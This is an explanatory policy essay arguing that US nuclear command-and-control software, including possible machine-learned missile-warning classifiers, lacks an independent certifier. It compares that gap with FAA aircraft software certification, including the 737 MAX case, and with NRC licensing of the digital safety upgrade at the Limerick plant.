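# The absence of an independent certification authority for nuclear command and control software

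## Nuclear command and control software and what certification means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, procedures and people through which a US president learns of an attack and directs nuclear forces. Much of it depends on software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve software that flies an airliner, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, but no comparable regulator approves NC3 software. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys the software, operates it and gives most of the approvals itself, under classification.

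The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that NC3 consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the military services and commands. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, counts more than 100 systems in the Air Force alone. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the services added the systems one mission at a time from the 1950s on. People who work on the result often call it a patchwork. Since 2018, the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, has been accountable for the condition of the whole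 system.

Officials summarize what they want from NC3 as "always/never", meaning that a president's order must always get through and a weapon must never go off without one. Missile warning is the part of NC3 that detects launches by satellite and radar, judges whether they are an attack, and reports it if so. It must likewise report every real attack and never report one that isn't happening. The usual measures of failure are the missed-detection rate, which is the share of real attacks or launches that go unreported, and the false alarm rate, which is the number of false attack reports per year of operation. Reducing one of these rates tends to increase the other.

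### The path of a warning

The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of a missile's motor during the boost phase, within minutes of liftoff. Software on the ground then turns the raw satellite data into something an operator can use. The Space Force is replacing that software with Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the command that is buying FORGE, the system already processes data from SBIRS and the older Defense Support Program satellites, and by early 2027 it should support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which keeps the round-the-clock strategic watch.

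Radars detect the missile later, in mid-course. The main sites are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. A system named Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment then combines the satellite and radar data. Under the principle of dual phenomenology, the assessment should draw on two independent sources that work by different physical means, here heat and radar reflection, so that one misleading light effect or broken machine does not produce a false warning from both.

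It is hard to tell from public sources how strictly that principle applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, state that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, allows that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The difference matters for judging the software because the satellites see a launch before the radars can. A strict two-sensor rule therefore delays the alert, while a looser rule leaves no second sensor to check the infrared processing for the first few minutes.

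Meanwhile, other software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases. Alerts go to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and are then taken up in a scripted series of conferences over secure lines. According to Hays, the early conferences assess the warning data, the next ones coordinate a response as the signs of a launch grow stronger, and the last ones oversee the sending of any order. The president, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM take part. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for the entire sequence, including the president's decision, and a missile from a submarine may leave only a few minutes.

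### Where AI enters the chain

Hays notes that by the 1970s the Defense Support Program, an early warning system, already used automatic recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes present-day early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the incoming information. A learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, would be a bigger change.

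There is little evidence that US strategic warning systems already use machine-learned components. Neither Sodders nor Space Operations Command, the Space Force command whose squadrons run the warning satellites and radars, mentions AI in describing FORGE. Development work is better documented. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter.

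In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, invited companies to submit proposals for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The system is to combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, no more than five seconds after the data arrive. Its alerts should carry confidence scores and be suitable for analysts or "automated workflows". Vendors must document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) covered the request as a missile defence story, and the request does not single out nuclear warning. But missile defence and nuclear warning may be less separate in practice than on paper, since some of the same radars serve both missions,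 as the Congressional Research Service points out.

The rest is forecast, and the forecasters disagree. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 has begun, and expect its main uses to be strategic warning and decision support. They acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they drew their inferences from speeches, policy documents and the AI companies' partnerships with the nuclear weapons laboratories. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". His first point fits poorly with the Senate testimony of General Anthony Cotton, who as commander of STRATCOM in March 2025 spoke of opportunities to move toward adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. By June 2026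 Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI less priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in protecting NC3 from cyberattack. The Pentagon has therefore declared an interest and paid for some development, but none of these writers documents a learned component in service for strategic warning.

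### A hypothetical classifier, and the limits of human control

A hypothetical plume classifier can help show what certification would involve. In this example, the Space Force adds a learned component to its ground software to sort infrared detections into missile plumes and harmless sources such as sun glint and fires. Engineers train it on past detections whose causes they know. Only the detections it labels as plumes go forward for tracking and comparison with radar. The classifier resembles the kinds of software that Agahi and Hays describe, but it does not represent an actual programme.

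Even a classifier that identified every plume correctly would not establish whether a launch was an attack, because satellite launches and missile tests also produce real plumes. Agahi distinguishes more generally between detecting a launch and deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

Declared US policy keeps people in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence authorization act adds that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

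That rule settles who decides, but it doesn't ensure that what the person sees is true. If the classifier mistakes sun glint for a missile plume, officers can see the detection and doubt it, as they did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They would have only minutes to do so, and Shanahan warns that people over-trust machines most readily when time is short and the stakes are high. If the classifier instead mistakes a plume for a fire, it discards the detection and officers see nothing to question. The radars may catch the missile later, with less time left. One could read the word "informing" in the 2022 pledge to require that a person look at every discarded detection, but then the filter would save no work. Shanahan worries more broadly that agreement about human control over launch draws attention away from false confidence in the information that leaders act on.

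### Testing, verification, certification and permission to operate

When an official says that software has been checked, that can mean several things. Testing means running the software and watching what it does. For the plume classifier, a team might feed in ten thousand recorded detections and count the errors. Verification is broader. It establishes whether the software meets its written requirements, using design reviews, code inspection and mathematical analysis as well as tests. Code inspection reveals less about a learned component, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

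Certification is a formal decision that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use, made by a body with the authority to refuse it. The decision covers only that use, so certifying a classifier to sort old recordings for analysts who study wildfires would not certify it for the live strategic watch. An office that can test the classifier and report its faults, but cannot withhold approval, is a tester or reviewer, not a certifier.

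Permission to operate is the decision to put a system to use and accept the remaining risk. On 23 September 2025, for example, the 11th Space Warning Squadron took "operational acceptance" of FORGE's data-processing software from Space Systems Command, which leads the programme. Sodders explains the term as official approval that a system is ready for real-world use. Both the squadron and the command belong to the Space Force. When Space Operations Command announced the acceptance, it praised the software's speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack without giving figures for any of them. Good test results may well support the acceptance, but an outsider has no way to know.

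Some NC3 systems go through a process called certification. Hays reports that SBIRS, the military's hardened communications satellites and its detectors of nuclear explosions have all been through it. He describes the process as formal and rigorous, meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even in a crisis or under attack. The directives and instructions that govern it are classified, so a reader without clearance cannot learn what the requirements are or whether SBIRS meets them. The process also does not cover every system that may affect a warning. Hays is concerned that the Pentagon is deploying large, mixed constellations of satellites that may contribute to NC3 but have no nuclear certification, faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. The Air Force has its own process, which it calls nuclear certification, for equipment, software, procedures and units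 that work with nuclear weapons.

All of this is self-certification, because the organisation or department that buys and operates the system also decides whether to certify it. Self-certification can be careful, and the people doing it may know the system better than any outsider would.

### Kinds of independence

An organisation can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others. Technical independence means the people who judge the plume classifier did not build it and choose their own methods. Ideally they also collect their own test data, since a gap in the developer's recordings, such as no fires at high latitudes, would otherwise be repeated in the test data and go unnoticed. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine and when, and report to someone other than the programme manager, whose schedule depends on the result. Financial independence means nobody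 in the programme can cut their budget in response to unwelcome findings.

A large department can arrange all of that internally by giving the work to a separate organisation with its own staff, chain of command and budget line. The developer's manager then has no authority over the evaluators, but the Secretary of Defense still does, and the secretary is also responsible for getting the system into service on time. Legal independence means that a statute places the certifier outside the department that operates the system, so that nobody in the department, including the secretary, can overrule its judgement or dismiss its head.

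Legal independence achieves little without the power to refuse software. Congress could create a separate office with clearances and access to every test record but no authority to block or delay the classifier's use on the watch floor. The 11th Space Warning Squadron could presumably have declined to accept FORGE, but it is not independent, because it is part of the service that ordered the software.

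Many people in the Department of Defense check NC3 software, but independent certification requires that someone outside the department, which operates the software, be able to reject it. For the plume classifier, that would take a body with access to the classified requirements and test data, and with the authority to keep the component out of service even if the Secretary of Defense objected.

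## How the FAA certifies aircraft software

The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation and neither builds nor operates airliners, so it has the legal independence that those who approve NC3 software lack. It approves software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. Its engineers examine a small share of the code, and the manufacturer's staff make many of the formal findings.

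### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, the approval of a design. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes a process of up to eight phases. Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets the procedure, and Part 25 sets the airworthiness standards for large airliners. At this point the FAA sees little more than drawings and basic data, so there is little for it to refuse. But the application date generally determines which version of the rules applies.

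The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet, and the FAA records it in the G-1 issue paper. The agency can reject the manufacturer's view of which rules apply, and it can write special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. *FAA Establishes Certification Basis For Electra EL9* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA closed the G-1 paper for the EL9, a nine-passenger hybrid-electric aircraft, in July 2026, so the project could move on to planning how to show compliance. The process can be slow. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving issue papers for air taxis and similar aircraft.

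The manufacturer next writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out what the software does, how dangerous its failure would be, and how engineers will develop and check it. Most manufacturers follow an industry standard called DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts that standard as one way to show compliance, but not the only one. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow every applicable part of it. The FAA can reject the plan if, for instance, the manufacturer has underestimated the danger of a failure. An objection at this stage causes the least rework, because little of the code exists yet.

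FAA specialists, or people acting for them, then usually audit the work in four stages. They start with the plans, return when much of the design and code exists, and again when much of the testing is complete. The last audit covers the finished software, its known faults and any departures from the plans. The auditors work from samples, for example by following one requirement through the design and code to the test that checks it, so they may miss a fault outside the samples. They can withhold approval until the manufacturer has dealt with their objections.

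The manufacturer must show that the design meets every rule in the certification basis and sign a statement to that effect. The FAA or its delegate then makes a finding of compliance for each rule, using test reports, analyses and flight tests. The agency can refuse any of these findings. A recent case concerned an anomaly in the flight management system of Boeing's 737 MAX. *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that certification of the newest version, the MAX 10, resumed in October 2026 after the FAA decided that the anomaly was not a safety risk.

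When the findings are complete and the FAA knows of no unsafe feature, it issues the type certificate. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) explains. A manufacturer needs approval to change the software later.

The FAA keeps its power over an aircraft after it enters service. If the agency learns of an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that describes the danger and sets a deadline for dealing with it. One directive deals with badly made overheat sensors that could fail to detect a hot air leak. Other directives have required new software or grounded a whole fleet. The agency needs prompt and honest reports from airlines and manufacturers to use this power well.

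### What DO-178C means by independence

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. The effects at levels B, C and D are hazardous, major and minor, and a failure at level E has no effect on safety. The manufacturer's engineers choose the level in a system safety assessment. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* notes that this assessment comes before the standard applies. If the engineers underestimate the danger, they can follow DO-178C fully and still check the software too lightly.

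Level A has 71 objectives by the usual count, and about 30 of them require independence. In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. The engineer who wrote a piece of flight control code can't also verify it against its requirements, but a colleague can, even one with the same manager and deadline. The standard therefore requires a limited form of technical independence inside the company, and leaves managerial and financial independence to other arrangements.

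### Delegation to the manufacturer

Federal law allows the FAA to let an applicant's own staff make some findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation, and the agency has relied on it for decades. In 2009 the agency gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of Boeing employees oversees tests and approves designs for the FAA. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that a new FAA office would review the unit's reports and audit its inspections. By 2024 the unit had more than 1,000 workers, according to Air Freight News.

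The practical case for delegation is strong because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do their work itself. But Boeing also pays these engineers, and it loses money when a finding delays an aircraft. The FAA tries to limit this risk by making the most important findings itself. To choose them well, it has to know which features are new or dangerous before examining them closely, and it did not know this about the 737 MAX.

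### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres this made the nose rise too readily. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software pushed the nose down, and it could do so again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

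The first version of MCAS activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to slower flight, dropped the g-force condition there and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In its safety assessment, Boeing still rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, because FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

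The FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's ODA unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and found the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's delegates knew about that test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

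On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to such a failure, but left the software in place. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months, according to Aviacion al Dia's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025).

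The official inquiries agreed on much of what went wrong technically. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabilizer movement alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, so no FAA team assessed it as a whole. The inquiries differed more over delegation. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and thought the delegates had an inherent conflict of interest. But a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and it favoured keeping delegation.

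These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a process that lets the applicant decide how to describe a new feature can fail even when everyone follows it. The FAA had full authority to refuse MCAS, but the certification engineers who might have used that authority did not know what the software could do.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's position now

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. It also approves each member of an ODA unit, and the act allows penalties for supervisors who interfere with those members' work.

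The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reduced its managers' opportunities to interfere with the delegates, but that retaliation was still possible, notably through pay and furlough decisions. Congress had made the delegates more independent of Boeing's managers, but they still depended on the company for their income.

As of late 2026, Boeing still holds its authorization. In 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted, Air Freight News reports. In May 2025 the agency renewed it for another three years, starting on 1 June. Separately, the FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors (FAA, 2025).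 It restored the right for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, because it had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA, 2026).

That comparison of finished aircraft is a sensible test of whether Boeing's inspectors approve badly built ones. This became urgent in January 2024, when a panel with four missing bolts blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. But the two MAXs that had crashed earlier had the software Boeing intended, and the comparison can't show whether Boeing's delegates would now catch a mistaken assumption in a design.

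### What the regulators accept for learned components

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one of them. A neural network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training, which can't be traced to requirements in this way. Standard measures of test coverage also don't work for neural networks. In ordinary software, code that the tests never run reveals a gap in the testing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 percent.

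The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, acknowledges that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned components. The FAA is willing to consider components that engineers train and then freeze, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. Each retrained version must go through the safety assessment again. Components that keep learning in service remain a research topic. In March 2026, the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* told companies with adaptive autopilots to consult the agency, which was still drafting its policy.

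The best-documented American case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who are free to ignore it. It is level D software. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Agreement on evidence comes before approval of a product, so Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, are generous in seeing this as a demonstration that existing processes can certify machine learning.

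The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set clearer limits on learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will at first accept them only below levels A and B, and only if engineers trained them on labelled examples before installation. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026. A planned second proposal would adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

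The two agencies hope to rely on a common standard that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

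According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the trained model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside the conditions it was trained for. A certifier would then have to see how the hypothetical plume classifier handles an unfamiliar kind of sun glint, even if its developers had kept careful records.

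Aviation levels don't apply to missile warning, but a classifier that could hide a real attack or contribute to a false alarm would surely belong at the equivalent of level A. Neither agency yet has a general method for approving a learned component at that level. A developer might argue for a lower rating because officers review the alerts, much as pilots can overrule the Collins tool. Boeing relied on a similar assumption when it expected pilots to correct MCAS. The argument is weaker still for plumes the classifier discards, because officers would never see them.

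### Military aircraft

The FAA certifies only civil aircraft. Under Pentagon policy, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each certify the airworthiness of their own aircraft. In the Air Force, senior engineers in the Life Cycle Management Center, which also buys most of the service's aircraft, hold that authority. These engineers may be independent of a particular programme manager, but they still work for the Defense Department. Self-certification is therefore normal for American military aircraft and is not unique to nuclear systems.

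The services sometimes use the FAA's work. The KC-46 tanker is based on the Boeing 767 airliner, and the FAA certified the basic aircraft and much of its added equipment before the Air Force approved it for military use. The Air Force chose that arrangement, however, and kept the final decision. Britain went further after a Nimrod patrol aircraft crashed in 2006, creating a separate regulator for military aviation inside its defence ministry.

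## How the NRC licenses reactor safety software

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because one agency had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it was also responsible for developing a civil nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. By the early 1970s many critics doubted that it would refuse to license a reactor it wanted built. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and the weapons and research programmes went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

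The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Self-certification of NC3 software looks more like the arrangement that Congress abolished, in which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

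### From application to inspection

A reactor protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and water level, and shuts the reactor down if a reading passes a set limit. Related systems start emergency cooling. A company that wants to replace analog versions of these systems with software generally has to apply to amend its operating licence. The application describes the design and explains why the plant would remain safe.

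Federal regulations require protection systems to meet IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or its predecessor IEEE 279 at older plants. The NRC's general design criteria also require that no single failure disable the protection and that a failing system leave the plant in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. The NRC endorses other IEEE standards as acceptable ways to meet its rules, including IEEE 7-4.3.2 on computers in safety systems and IEEE 1012 on verification and validation. An applicant may use another method if it can justify it.

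The requirement for a safe state is hard to apply to missile warning. When a boiling water reactor's protection system loses power, the control rods go in and the chain reaction stops. A warning system has no equivalent default, because a false alarm and a missed attack could both be disastrous.

In the next step, independent verification and validation, a team separate from the designers checks the software against its requirements and tests whether the finished system does its job. The team may work for the same vendor as the designers. The applicant supervises the vendor, and NRC staff review the plans and audit the records.

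The NRC pays particular attention to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate channels at once. Four copies of a sensor channel protect a reactor well against a broken wire, but not against a mistake in the software that all four run. A policy dating from 1993 requires applicants to assume that such a failure happens and show that the plant could cope. Applicants usually rely on a backup built with different technology, or on action by the operators. NRC staff later noted that the policy did not allow applicants to use risk estimates to decide whether a plant needed an automatic backup, and in 2023 the commissioners changed the policy to allow this.

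The staff set out their findings in a safety evaluation. They may also have advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts established by Congress. The ACRS must review applications for new reactors, but not every amendment, and it cannot refuse a licence. It often influences software through general guidance. In March 2024, for example, ACRS members sent the staff a letter on draft guidance about common-cause failure. The staff later used that guidance in the case below.

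The NRC also announces the proposed amendment in the Federal Register, and anyone whose interests it may affect can ask for a hearing before a panel of licensing judges. To get one, the person must show a real stake in the outcome and raise a specific dispute. If the NRC staff find that the change involves no significant hazard, they can issue the amendment before a hearing.

The amendment changes the plant's licence and its technical specifications, which state what equipment must be working for the reactor to run. If too little of it is working, the company must take the remedial steps they prescribe or shut down the reactor. NRC inspectors based at each plant check that the company complies. Unlike the FAA, the NRC does not let the applicant's staff make findings on its behalf.

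### The Limerick upgrade

The power company Constellation runs two boiling water reactors at its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant with permission to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million. The new system reads the existing sensors and compares the results across four divisions. For emergency cooling, it generally acts when two of the four agree. It runs on Common Q, a Westinghouse computer platform that the NRC had already approved, so NRC staff could concentrate on what was new at Limerick.

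Constellation applied on 26 September 2022, and the NRC accepted the application for review that December. Earlier that year, Constellation had asked for separate approval of its common-cause analysis, but it withdrew the request and left the question to the main review. In September 2023 it had to replace the entire application because it had mistakenly included proprietary information in the public version.

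The hardest dispute concerned component interface modules, small devices that pass commands from the protection system to individual pumps and valves. Each contains a chip with logic that engineers configure before use. Constellation planned a backup system built with different technology, but the backup sent its commands through the same modules. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), which contains the staff's safety evaluation, explains that if all the modules failed together, nobody in the control room could operate the emergency cooling equipment through either system. Operators could still insert the control rods with hardwired buttons, but the reactor would still need cooling because it keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

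Constellation maintained that the modules were not vulnerable to a common-cause failure, but in July 2025 the NRC staff replied that the company had not justified this. According to NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* (2025), the company planned to stop arguing that the module had enough internal diversity and to rely on testing alone. But its latest tests covered only the chip's logic, not the logic and the hardware together. The staff listed nine options, including completing the missing tests, redesigning the module, routing the backup around it (as at the newer Vogtle reactors in Georgia), and keeping hardwired controls for starting the safety systems from the control room. The staff warned that some options might take too long for the planned installation in April 2026.

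In September 2025 Constellation answered with more evidence. It reported that simulations in 2015 had exercised every branch of the logic and that new ones in 2025 had covered every combination of inputs. A mathematical tool had checked that the circuit design matched the simulated logic. The company also analysed how each electronic part might fail.

The NRC staff accepted much of this but not all of it. They judged the module too complex to count as a simple device that could be approved on testing alone. Their audit found that the simulations could test some requirements only partly and others not at all, and that the 2025 tests had left out some inputs. NRC guidance describes testing a finished chip with unexpected inputs, but the staff were shown no such test. The later tests of the assembled equipment used expected inputs, so they were poorly suited to finding hidden design faults.

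The staff nevertheless approved the design. They concluded that testing had made a common-cause failure much less likely, that the system would promptly alert operators to one, and that operators could respond by other means. Some of those responses take place outside the control room, although the usual policy calls for controls inside it. The staff accepted this alternative because existing procedures covered the actions and the staff considered them feasible.

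The NRC arguably settled for less than its own guidance describes, but its engineers found the weak point, rejected the first justification and obtained further evidence before approving anything. Outsiders can follow the argument because the NRC published the evaluation with only the trade secrets removed. Nothing comparable exists for the missile warning software that the Space Force accepted in 2025.

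The review also shows that the checkers can have limited independence. NRC staff confirmed from an organisation chart that Westinghouse's designers and its verification team reported to different directors, but both teams worked for Westinghouse. The NRC relied heavily on the companies' tests, and its independent role was to judge whether those tests were good enough.

The NRC staff counted 51 differences between the production equipment and the tested specimens, and 68 anomalies in the electromagnetic tests. Because some hardware questions remained open, they required Constellation, as a condition of the licence, to finish the outstanding tests before restarting a reactor with the new system. Neither the state of Pennsylvania nor the public commented on the proposed amendments, so only the NRC scrutinised them from outside. It issued the amendments on 2 January 2026, more than three years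 after the application.

Even so, Constellation seems to have missed its April date. Constellation's (2026) account of the spring refuelling mentions work on the cooling towers and generator but not the protection system. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), from July, treats the installation as still to come. The reactor now runs for about two years between refuellings, so the next convenient opportunity to install the system there may not come until 2028.

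Outside review has drawbacks, which may include reduced safety if it keeps old equipment in use for longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) says that regulatory barriers largely prevented the modernisation of the most important reactor safety systems, but that a streamlined process, used by Limerick, has mostly overcome them. Under that process, the NRC can approve a design before the final factory tests are complete if it trusts the company's plan for supervising its vendor.

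### Artificial intelligence in reactors

The NRC has published plans and advice on AI, but it does not appear to have approved a machine-learning component for a reactor safety function. Its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* mainly covers preparing the agency to review proposals to use AI. The plan distinguishes AI that gives people information from AI that makes decisions, with or without supervision, and calls for closer scrutiny as autonomy increases. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, which advise developers to consider both a system's autonomy and how serious its failure could be. Neither document sets a test for approving a neural network for use in a protection system. The known uses of AI are more modest, such as a tool that helps staff at California's Diablo Canyon plant search technical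 documents.

The Limerick dispute suggests that the hypothetical plume classifier would be hard to get approved. The NRC was reluctant to rely on testing alone for Constellation's chip, a much simpler device, even though Constellation could at least try to simulate every combination of its inputs. Even an infrared image of 10 by 10 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, has about 10<sup>240</sup> possible versions, so the classifier's developers would have to base their case on a sample of images.

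The common-cause policy is more useful here. A certifier could ask the Space Force whether the radars would leave the president enough time if the classifier discarded every real plume. It could then ask what would happen if the classifier reported a burst of false ones. At Limerick, the NRC required the applicant to analyse both kinds of failure, with the protection system failing to act and acting when it should not. This approach doesn't require anyone to explain how a neural network works internally, but it does require a second source of warning that doesn't share the classifier's faults.

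### The NRC's independence since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent regulatory agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and attorney general. A second order, in May, told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, and cut the ACRS to the minimum the law requires. On 13 June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

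The NRC has also changed how it describes its purpose. Its announcement about Limerick lists "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" among the agency's purposes. Congress had already pushed in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to license more efficiently. A regulator can work promptly without promoting the industry, but the new wording comes close to combining regulation with promotion, which Congress separated in 1974.

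On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law protected from dismissal much as it protected NRC commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions. On the same day, the court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing that institution's distinct history.

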